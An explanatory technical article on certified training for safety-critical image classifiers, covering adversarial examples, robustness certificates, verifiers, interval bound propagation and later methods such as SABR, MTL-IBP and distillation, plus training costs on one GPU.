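# The Cost and Practicality of Certified Training for Safety-Critical Vision Systems

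## What a robustness certificate says about an image classifier

Certified training refers to methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a computer can later prove that small changes to an image won't change the network's prediction. Researchers developed these methods after finding that ordinary networks, even very accurate ones, almost entirely lack this property. Such proofs appeal to people who build systems for reading medical scans, inspecting manufactured parts or steering vehicles, where mistakes can be serious and people can't check every image. Certified training also takes more computing time and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Whether an organisation with a single graphics processor (GPU) should use it depends first on what such a proof covers.

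An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score, called a logit, for each possible class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first showed that deliberately chosen changes, too small for a person to see, can overturn the prediction. It also introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images.

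The easiest explanation to follow of why adversarial examples work is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, so one grey level is 1/255 of the range from black to white. In a model that only multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, an attacker can raise each value by a small amount ε where the weight is positive and lower it by ε where the weight is negative. This changes the sum by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, and weights of roughly equal size, its typical effect is about 55 times smaller (the square root of 3,072).

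Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training it on images with random noise left the error at 86% to 90%, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%. So a team that tests its model by adding camera noise learns very little about the worst case. Later networks still have this problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network that classifies 94.78% of small colour photographs correctly, but 0% once an attacker may shift each value by eight grey levels.

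### Perturbation sets, margins and certificates

To prove anything about "small changes", one has to say which changes count. The perturbation set of an image contains all the altered versions that a proof must cover. In certified training it is nearly always the set of images in which every pixel value differs from the original by at most ε:

B_ε(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

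The number ε is the radius. A radius of 2/255 allows each value to move up or down by as much as two grey levels (a colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue). Each of the 3,072 values can then take five possible levels, which gives 5 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with more than 2,000 digits and far too many to check one at a time. The set still excludes some changes that matter for cameras. Sliding a picture sideways by one pixel changes the values along any sharp edge by far more than two grey levels, so blur, rotation and movement need perturbation sets of their own.

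The margin is the score of one class minus the score of a rival. If a network that inspects castings gives "crack" a score of 4.1 and "sound" a score of 2.6, the margin is 1.5 and the prediction is "crack". The margin varies across the perturbation set, and the prediction flips wherever it drops below zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the problem as a minimisation, which finds the smallest margin over all altered images and all rival classes, and check whether that margin is greater than zero.

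A certificate is a proof that the classifier's prediction stays the same for every image in a given set. If a program can show that the casting's margin never falls below 0.3 in the set, the prediction "crack" holds for all of those images. The definition in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) makes explicit that a certified prediction is stable, but an uncertified one is not necessarily unstable. When a certificate is missing, an adversarial example may exist, or the proof may just have been too hard to find.

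### Standard, attack and certified accuracy

Researchers summarise a model with three percentages, all measured on a labelled test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images the model classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack they tried, often a collection of search programs called AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is the share the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier (a program that looks for proofs) has proved that the prediction stays the same across the whole perturbation set.

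For a given model, test set and radius, standard accuracy is always at least as high as attack accuracy, which is always at least as high as certified accuracy. An image counts toward certified accuracy only if there is a proof that the model classifies every member of its perturbation set correctly. No attack confined to that set can then succeed, so the image also counts toward attack accuracy. Any image that counts toward attack accuracy also counts toward standard accuracy, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered image.

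The quantity of interest, the share of images on which the model is robust, lies somewhere between certified and attack accuracy. Attack accuracy is only an upper bound because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, a stronger attack may exist that nobody has found yet. In practice, it has often been far too high. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack against 49 published defences in 2020, they got lower accuracy than the original publications in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

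Certified accuracy can underestimate robustness, sometimes by a wide margin. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that compares the main training methods under equal conditions, includes networks trained adversarially, meaning on the worst altered images an attack can find. On small colour photographs at radius 2/255, one such network reached 88.67% standard accuracy and 72.41% attack accuracy. Its certified accuracy was about zero, as the verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images and certified none of them. The network may well be robust on most of its images, but there is no proof. Certified training is meant to close the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy. One certified network on the same benchmark had a gap of only about three points, though its standard accuracy was lower.

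### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true case. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses these definitions. Soundness makes the output a proof, so verifiers differ mainly in completeness.

An incomplete verifier quickly computes limits that are guaranteed to contain the network's scores but may be wider than necessary. Interval bounds are the simplest kind. If the casting's true worst margin is 0.3 but the computed lower limit is −0.2, the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it. *FAME* (2026) describes this outcome as a "don't know" state.

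The slack comes from the network's switching units, which in most of these networks are ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. When its input is positive for some images in the perturbation set and negative for others, an incomplete verifier has to cover both behaviours with one rough approximation. A complete verifier can instead split the problem into two cases, with the unit on or off, and treat each exactly. As *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) sets out, an incomplete check needs a fixed number of passes through the network, whereas splitting on *s* such units can produce 2ˢ cases, or about a million for twenty units.

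Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Current verifiers therefore combine exact and incomplete methods. In branch and bound, described by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, the verifier splits the problem into parts, runs an incomplete method on each part, and splits further only where that method fails. For each test image, Melis and colleagues check the label, run AutoAttack, and then try interval bounds followed by a series of tighter and slower bounds. They use branch and bound as the last resort and set an overall limit of 1,000 seconds. The running times of these steps differ greatly. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports around 0.02 milliseconds per image for interval bounds on small networks.

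Even a complete verifier can reach its time limit without an answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how the annual competition for these programs scores results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A verifier earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong result. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which Melis and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues use for their certified accuracies.

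All these proofs assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but a deployed network rounds them. Szász and colleagues used this difference to build networks for which every verifier they tested gave wrong results.

A robustness certificate concerns one network, one image and one perturbation set. For manufacturers of medical devices or aircraft parts, certification means an authority's decision to approve a product for a particular use. Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees "essential for certification and reliability" in safety-critical applications, where "certification" seems to mean this kind of official approval. Robustness certificates might serve as evidence in an application for approval, but even a large number of them does not constitute approval.

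### What changes once the system is running

On a benchmark, the verifier proves that the classifier predicts the correct class throughout the perturbation set. A hospital or factory does not know the correct class in advance, so run-time certification proves only that the network's own prediction is stable. In the standard procedure, as Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, the system certifies each image as it arrives and uses the prediction if the certificate succeeds. Otherwise it abstains, which in practice means passing the image to a person or a fallback system.

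A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every X-ray "healthy" would earn a certificate on every image, at any radius, and miss every sick patient. More realistic models also make certified mistakes. Zargarbashi and colleagues report results on a large collection of photographs for randomized smoothing, a statistical method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The method certified 70.06% of the images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified, so roughly one in five certified predictions was wrong.

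A run-time certificate can show that small changes to an image before it reached the classifier did not affect its label. Let x be the clean original, which the operator never sees, and let x̃ be the image that arrives, perhaps after tampering. Assume that no pixel value differs between them by more than ε. A certificate of radius ε on x̃ proves that the network gives the same label to every image within ε of x̃. Since x is one of those images, the network would have given it the same label.

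The operator doesn't need the original image or to know whether anyone tampered with it. The argument holds only if any change is no larger than ε. It also depends on the symmetry, which Zargarbashi and colleagues show can fail for text. If an attacker may insert words, the certificate has to cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, apply the same reasoning to stickers placed in a scene, certifying images that may already contain an adversarial patch. They note that their theory covers "robustness but not correctness".

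An attacker who cannot change the prediction may still be able to remove its certificate. Suppose the prediction is stable only within ε of the clean image. An altered image at the edge of that region has its own perturbation set, which extends as far as 2ε from the clean image, where the prediction may change. For every altered version to keep its certificate at 2/255, the prediction must be stable within 4/255 of the clean image. Patches can cause a severe form of this problem. Zhou and colleagues proved that, under an existing family of defences that mask parts of the image, a patched image that fools the underlying classifier can never receive a certificate. Certified accuracy on clean images therefore tends to overstate how many certificates a system would issue under attack, and an operator should expect more abstentions than it suggests.

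### The benchmarks behind the numbers

Most results in certified training come from three public image datasets and one network, CNN7, which Kaulen and colleagues call the *de facto* standard. CNN7 is small by current standards. It has seven convolutional and linear layers, all but the last followed by normalisation and ReLUs. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that Mao and colleagues measured for CNN7 after ordinary training, which does not aim for robustness.

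| Collection | Content | Image size | Values per image | Usual radii | Standard accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs in 10 classes | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet | photographs in 200 classes | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 1/255 | 47.96% |

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others, with 0.3 equal to about 76 grey levels. They are tolerable because the digits are almost pure black and white, so ink is still easy to tell from background after a large change in grey. A certificate at radius 0.3 on MNIST is no reason to expect one on an X-ray in which the finding is a faint difference in grey. On TinyImageNet, CNN7 classifies fewer than half of the images correctly even with ordinary training, which limits how high certified accuracy can be.

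All of these images are tiny. A greyscale X-ray or inspection photograph of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels contains 4 million values, about 1,300 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Developers commonly shrink such pictures before classifying them, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, still has 150,528 values, 49 times the CIFAR-10 figure. Image size affects robustness as well as computing time. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attacker can shift the output by up to ε × *m* × *n*, so at a fixed radius the possible shift grows with the number of values unless the weights shrink to match. Using a smaller picture limits this shift but risks losing a hairline crack or a small nodule. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets or to other kinds of perturbation.

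## How training with interval bounds works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the correct class falls behind its rivals. Training for robustness aims at the largest loss that any image in the perturbation set can produce. It looks for weights that make this quantity small on average over the training images:

L_worst(x, y) = max { L(f(x′), y) : x′ in B_ε(x) }

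f(x′) is the network's scores on the altered image x′, y is the correct class and L is the loss. Finding the maximum exactly is as hard as verification, and training would have to do it for every image on every pass through the data, so practical methods use an estimate. Adversarial training uses the loss at an attacked image, which can be too low but never too high. Certified training, in its original form, computes an upper bound on the loss over the whole set.

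Interval bound propagation (IBP) gets such a limit with the least computation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues turned it into a training method that worked well in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). The leading methods of 2026 still include IBP.

### Passing a box through the network

IBP keeps a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. These limits form a box with a centre μ and a radius r in each dimension. At the input, the centre is the image and every radius is ε, so the box matches the perturbation set exactly.

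A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b (convolutions are a special case). The box changes as follows:

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

The matrix |W| is W with every minus sign removed. When an input with weight −3 changes, it moves the output three times as far in the opposite direction. In the worst case, all the inputs push the output the same way, so their contributions to the radius add up. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

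ReLUs are easier to handle because a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so IBP can apply the ReLU to the lower and upper limits separately. The midpoint and half-width of the resulting interval are the centre and radius for the next layer. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

At the output, IBP computes a lower limit mᵢ on the margin of the correct class over each rival class i. The loss is the usual cross-entropy formula, with these guaranteed margins in place of the actual ones:

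L_IBP = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

If this number is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every mᵢ is positive, so the prediction is provably stable. The calculation consists of multiplications, additions and maxima, so gradient descent can reduce L_IBP as it would an ordinary loss.

### A stable prediction that IBP fails to certify

A network with two inputs and two hidden units can show where IBP loses precision. Let the input be (0.6, 0.4) and ε = 0.1. The hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and the margin of the correct class over the only other class is h2 − 2·h1 − 0.1. On the unaltered input, h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 1.0, so the margin is 0.5.

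| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| x1 + x2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| h2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| margin | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

The lower limit on the margin is 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1, so IBP can't certify the prediction. Yet the prediction is stable. Neither ReLU's input goes below zero anywhere in the box, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged and the margin simplifies:

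(x1 + x2) − 2(x1 − x2) − 0.1 = 3·x2 − x1 − 0.1

This is smallest when x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.3, where it equals 0.1.

The IBP bound is loose because it combines h1 = 0.4 with h2 = 0.8. Within the perturbation set, h1 is 0.4 only at the input (0.7, 0.3), where h2 is 1.0, and h2 is 0.8 only at (0.5, 0.3), where h1 is 0.2. The only input that gives both values is (0.6, 0.2), which lies outside the set. The box after the first layer holds a correct range for each hidden unit but doesn't capture that both units depend on the same two pixels. Each ReLU here is either on for the whole box or off for the whole box, so all of the looseness comes from the linear layers.

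The error comes entirely from x1. Raising x1 lowers the margin through h1, with a combined weight of −2, and raises it through h2, with a weight of +1, so the true effect is −1. IBP adds the absolute values of these weights and gets 3, which overstates the size of the effect by 2. Multiplied by the radius of 0.1, this accounts for the whole gap between the true worst margin of 0.1 and the IBP limit of −0.1. For x2, the weights are +2 and +1, which have the same sign, so IBP introduces no error. As the radius ε grows, the true worst margin falls as 0.5 − 4ε, while the IBP limit falls as 0.5 − 6ε. The prediction is stable up to a radius of 0.125, but IBP can prove this only up to about 0.083.

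The loss is 0.474 on the clean input, 0.644 in the true worst case and 0.744 under IBP. Training on the IBP loss therefore penalizes the network for 0.100 more loss than any allowed perturbation can cause.

Gowal and colleagues removed one source of slack by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of scores. Suppose the two classes in the example score 2·h2 − h1 and h2 + h1 + 0.1. Computing limits for each score and then subtracting gives a lower limit of 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 on the difference. Subtracting the formulas first gives h2 − 2·h1 − 0.1, which has a tighter lower limit of −0.1. They found that merging the steps gave a small but consistent gain in accuracy.

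### Starting with a radius of zero

The slack is much larger in a large network with random weights. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) measures it with a ratio called tightness, which is the radius of the smallest box containing all the true outputs divided by the radius of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the example, it is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 units between them, Mao and colleagues calculated a tightness of 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. They also proved that tightness shrinks exponentially as layers are added.

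A loss computed from such bounds barely reflects the network's real behaviour, so Gowal and colleagues start with ε = 0, where the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise ε to its target. Their experiments showed that this schedule is necessary. The target may be larger than the radius at which they later test the network, which they found improved results on new images.

They also mix the ordinary loss with the bounded one:

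L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_IBP

The weight κ starts at 1, so the network first learns to classify, and falls to 1/2 during training. Kaulen and colleagues describe a version in which κ falls to 0, and add that some later researchers considered the transition unnecessary. The slow increase in ε originally took hundreds of epochs (passes through the training set). According to Kaulen and colleagues, a 2021 method by Shi and others shortened it with special starting weights, an extra penalty term and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network.

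The network adapts to the bounds if training introduces them gradually. To check this, Gowal and colleagues compared the error rates that IBP and an exact solver could guarantee for the same networks trained with IBP. IBP's guarantees were nearly as good as the solver's on MNIST at radius 0.3 (8.21% against 8.05%) and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (68.44% against 67.96%). The gap was larger on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (55.88% against 49.98%), so at small radii a slower verifier can still find proofs that IBP misses.

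### CROWN-IBP

Training with tighter bounds would be an obvious improvement. CROWN, an incomplete method, bounds each unit's value with two linear expressions, one from below and one from above. When the input z of a ReLU may lie anywhere between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the upper expression is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower expression is z if u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise. CROWN then works backwards from the margin, replacing each unit with one of these expressions until only pixels remain. In the example above, both ReLUs are certain to be on, so this produces 3·x2 − x1 − 0.1 and the correct worst margin of 0.1.

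Full CROWN repeats the backward substitution for the units of every layer, which takes a lot of time and memory. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and substitutes backwards only once, from the output. While ε rises, a second weight β gradually moves the loss from CROWN-IBP bounds to plain IBP bounds, so the tighter bounds are there to help early in training. Kaulen and colleagues mention a later refinement, loss fusion, which computes the loss directly instead of bounding every difference between scores.

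### Why looser bounds train better networks

Researchers had repeatedly noticed that networks trained with tight bounds end up with fewer certificates, which seems odd. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They first scored the tightness of five kinds of bound by measuring how many predictions of one ordinary MNIST network each could certify as the radius grew. This score is the area under a curve and is unrelated to the ratio of Mao and colleagues. Then they trained the same network with each kind of bound and measured certified accuracy at radius 0.3. In the table, DeepZ encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines, and hBox uses intervals for undecided ReLUs but keeps exact expressions elsewhere. The CROWN-IBP row refers to training with those bounds throughout, without the move to plain IBP.

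| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy | Loss continuous? | Low sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one kind of bound is always tighter than another, the best possible network under the tighter bound can be certified on at least as many inputs. Since hBox is always tighter than IBP and still did worse, gradient descent must be failing to find good weights. The researchers give two reasons for this failure.

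A tiny change in a weight can make some bounds jump. Take a unit ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For w between −1 and 1, its true minimum is 1. CROWN computes this minimum correctly when w is zero or negative. When w becomes positive, CROWN switches its lower expression from 0 to x + w, and the computed minimum drops from 1 to w, which is nearly 0 just after the switch. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. IBP is generally looser, but here it returns the exact minimum of 1 on both sides of the jump. Large networks have many such units, and the jumps accumulate.

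The other reason is sensitivity, which concerns how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN divide one bound by another at each undecided ReLU, and these fractions multiply from layer to layer. Jovanović and colleagues showed that the result can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 2 × 3ᴮ × Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of units per layer and B is the number of later pairs of ReLU and linear layers. For three layers of weights with 100 units each, that is 60,000. This is an upper limit, and a real network may behave better, but such a function can have many dips in which gradient descent gets stuck.

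Every kind of bound that lost to IBP in the table has at least one of the two defects. The pattern held across four image datasets, except on one small network, where CROWN-IBP bounds did 0.7 points better. When the same group modified the bounds to fix one defect, the change usually made another worse, and none of the variants beat IBP. The explanation fits the evidence well, though the networks were small and the authors could not say how much each property contributes. They also note that the full CROWN-IBP schedule, which ends with interval bounds, often does better than IBP alone.

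Mao and colleagues studied how IBP training changes the network. In the worked example, slack arose because two routes from x1 to the margin had opposite signs. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all routes from any given input to any given output have the same sign. Training on the IBP loss pushes the weights toward this condition. In a small CIFAR-10 network, it raised tightness to as much as 0.98, while adversarial training hardly changed it.

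This agreement in sign lowers standard accuracy because the network can't weight features against each other as freely. A two-layer linear network with *d* inputs and *d* outputs combines into a table of *d*² weights, but only 2*d* − 1 of their signs can be chosen freely if the interval bounds are exact. With *d* = 100, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. The same analysis helps explain why the field settled on a network as shallow as CNN7. With IBP training, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers, whereas widening the layers kept helping, with diminishing returns.

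Mao and colleagues also found that high tightness is generally unnecessary for robustness. This leaves room for methods that use interval bounds more sparingly.

### SABR: a small box around an attacked image

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. SABR passes a small box through the network instead of the whole perturbation set, taking the box from the part of the set where an attack found the highest loss.

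The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the set, takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the set. Call the result x*. SABR then chooses a smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1. It moves x* inwards until it lies within ε − τ of the original image, so that the small box fits inside the perturbation set. The loss is the ordinary IBP loss on the small box:

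L_SABR = L_IBP computed on B_τ(x′), where x′ is x* after the move

In the worked example, a successful attack finds the point (0.7, 0.3). With λ = 0.1, the small box has radius 0.01 and centre (0.69, 0.31). Interval bounds on this box give h1 ≤ 0.40 and h2 ≥ 0.98, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.98 − 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.08. This is much closer to the true worst case of 0.1 than the full box's bound of −0.1. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP, and shrinking λ to zero gives adversarial training.

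In a deep network, the benefit is larger than the toy example suggests. Müller and colleagues proved that when most ReLU inputs are negative, as they are in trained networks, the average radius after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the radius before it. A box one tenth as wide at the input therefore produces a box much less than a tenth as wide at the output. They also compared the direction in which each loss changes the weights with the direction that would improve standard accuracy. On a scale where 1 means the two directions are identical, SABR scored 0.81 and IBP 0.56.

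However, the small box no longer covers the whole set, so the loss on it is not a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss. Suppose the attack in the example had stopped at (0.5, 0.3), where the margin is 0.3. The small box would then be centred at (0.51, 0.31), and interval bounds would give a margin of at least 0.26 within it. The corresponding loss is 0.57, below the true worst case of 0.64.

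### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum of two losses

MTL-IBP obtains a similar compromise without a small box. It computes the loss at an attacked image and the IBP loss on the full perturbation set, and adds them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_IBP

A similar method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins before computing the loss. With α = 0.1, the example gives a mixed margin of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.08. SABR with λ = 0.1 gives the same number because the toy network is linear inside the box, but the two methods differ in real networks.

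*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the losses used by SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP as "expressive", meaning that a single parameter, α, raises the loss continuously from the attack loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. The attack loss underestimates the true worst-case loss and the IBP loss overestimates it, so a value in between may be closer than either. No theorem fixes the right α, so developers find it by trial. Useful values can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 in a related loss on TinyImageNet, and found that lowering the weight improved certified accuracy up to a point, after which certified accuracy fell sharply.

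When α is below 1, the sum is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit, because the attack term may underestimate the worst-case loss by more than the IBP term makes up for. Kaulen and colleagues mention that SABR may also multiply the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which deliberately makes them too narrow. They also mention that MTL-IBP can run its attack over a larger radius than the one it aims to certify.

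### CC-DIST and AD-CERT: learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost standard accuracy through distillation, which trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network that is accurate but almost impossible to certify, and the student has the same architecture.

CC-DIST, from De Palma, asks the student to match the teacher's features, meaning the values just before the last linear layer. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the clean image and hᵢ(x_adv) the student's on an attacked one, with IBP limits lᵢ and uᵢ for the student over the whole set. CC-DIST pulls both limits towards the attacked value,

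l̃ᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ(x_adv) + α · lᵢ

ũᵢ = (1 − α) · hᵢ(x_adv) + α · uᵢ

and penalises whichever end is further from the teacher:

L_CC-DIST = L_CC-IBP + β · Σᵢ max{ (l̃ᵢ − tᵢ)², (ũᵢ − tᵢ)² }

(This β sets the strength of the imitation and is unrelated to the β in CROWN-IBP.) For example, let the teacher's feature be 1.0, the student's attacked feature 0.8 and the student's limits 0.2 and 1.9. With α = 0.1, the two ends are 0.74 and 0.91, and the penalty is 0.26², or about 0.07. The student can reduce it by moving its feature towards the teacher's or by narrowing its bounds. De Palma uses the same α in both parts of the loss, so that imitation and certification give the same relative weight to the attack and the bounds.

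AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's final predictions and leaves the interval bounds out of the imitation:

L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) · KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α · L_IBP

P stands for the probabilities that a network assigns to the classes, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows the more they differ. The student receives the attacked image and is trained to reproduce the teacher's prediction for the clean one. Melis and colleagues proved that this has the same effect on the weights as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. They think the softer target helps. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin, whereas a teacher that gives "crack" 90% and "sound" 10% sets a target margin of ln 9, or about 2.2.

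The student has to be trained on attacked images. When Melis and colleagues trained a student to copy a robust teacher on clean images only, the student's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was more than 41 percentage points below the teacher's. The teacher also has to be robust, since De Palma got worse results with ordinary teachers.

AD-CERT moves furthest from a true bound. The attack term in MTL-IBP is a valid lower limit on the worst-case loss, but the divergence in AD-CERT is only a substitute for one and can exceed that loss. If a student gives the correct class 99.9% throughout the perturbation set, its worst-case loss is about 0.001, but its divergence from the 90% teacher is 0.37. AD-CERT therefore lacks the expressive property that De Palma's approach builds on, yet it still works. In a rerun with shared teachers and settings, Melis and colleagues certified more images with AD-CERT,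 while CC-DIST kept more standard accuracy. They concede that further tuning of CC-DIST might narrow the difference, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind of imitation is better.

### Why the final certificate is still sound

None of these shortcuts weakens the certificate, which is a statement about the trained network. After training, a verifier takes the network and an image and searches for a proof that covers the entire perturbation set at the full radius. It doesn't use the attacked images, λ, α or the teacher. A poor training loss leads to a network with few certificates, but it can't make a false certificate pass a sound verifier.

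Even a true upper bound during training would not replace this step, because the IBP loss covers only the training images and a deployed system receives new ones.

The choice of loss affects which verifier is strong enough. Müller and colleagues trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks with different values of λ and checked each with three verifiers. At λ = 1, which is plain IBP training, interval bounds certified almost as many images as branch and bound. As λ fell, the number certified by interval bounds dropped quickly, while the number certified by branch and bound rose before declining. One reason is the number of undecided ReLUs, each of which branch and bound may have to split on. Over a perturbation set of radius 2/255, interval bounds left 1.18% of ReLUs undecided in an IBP network, 3.67% in a SABR network and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one.

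An organisation that trains with plain IBP can therefore certify most of the certifiable images using about as much computation as two predictions. SABR, MTL-IBP and the two distillation methods usually produce a more accurate network, but many of its certificates require a slower verifier.

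## What certified training costs on a single GPU

The total time for certified training is the time per training step multiplied by the number of steps in a run and the number of runs. On small images, a single run takes a few hours on a desktop graphics card. Most of the total time comes from repeating the run to find good settings and from using larger images.

### The cost of one step

An ordinary training step passes a batch of images forward through the network, then works backwards to find how each weight should change. This takes time T. Melis and colleagues give the time per training step for each method in multiples of T. IBP takes 2T. SABR and MTL-IBP take (M + 2)T because they add an attack of M steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. The two distillation methods add a forward pass through the teacher. A SABR training step with eight attack steps therefore takes about ten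 times as long as an ordinary step, and one with a single attack step takes about three times as long.

Measured slowdowns are somewhat smaller than these multiples. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues timed CIFAR-10 training on one RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer card. An ordinary epoch took 30.0 seconds and an IBP epoch took 54.8 seconds, 1.8 times as long. CROWN-IBP took 78.5 seconds per epoch while ε was rising.

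The number of attack steps can affect training time more than the number of epochs. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs with eight attack steps at radius 2/255, and for 240 epochs with one attack step at 8/255. The 160-epoch run took 7.4 hours and the 240-epoch run took 4.4, a ratio of 1.7. If we ignore the teacher, the formula gives 1,600 and 720 ordinary epochs, a ratio of 2.2.

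### How schedules shrank from thousands of epochs to 160

Early certified training was slow mainly because it needed so many epochs. On CIFAR-10, the original IBP schedule had 3,200 epochs, and a 2020 version of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion had 2,000, including 900 of warm-up. These took about 45 and 58 GPU-hours, based on the times that Shi and colleagues collected and counting all four GPUs that each run used. CROWN-IBP without loss fusion took about 101 GPU-hours.

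Shi and colleagues found two reasons why a shorter warm-up failed. One was that the interval bounds explode in an untrained network. On average, each layer multiplies the width of the box by

(n / 2) × E|W|

where n is the number of inputs to each unit and E|W| is the average size of a weight. A common way of choosing random starting weights, called Xavier initialisation, makes this factor √n / 4. The first fully connected layer of CNN7 has 32,768 inputs per unit on CIFAR-10, so it widens the box 45 times. The researchers instead drew the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π) / n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

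The other reason was that too many ReLUs switched off permanently. A ReLU that is off for the whole box outputs zero, so its bounds are as tight as possible, and reducing the IBP loss tends to push units into this state. A network with many dead units has less capacity to classify. Batch normalisation after every layer counteracts this by re-centring the values. Shi and colleagues also added a penalty during warm-up that keeps the bounds tight and the units balanced. In their ablation, batch normalisation alone provided 2.4 points of a nearly four-point gain in certified accuracy.

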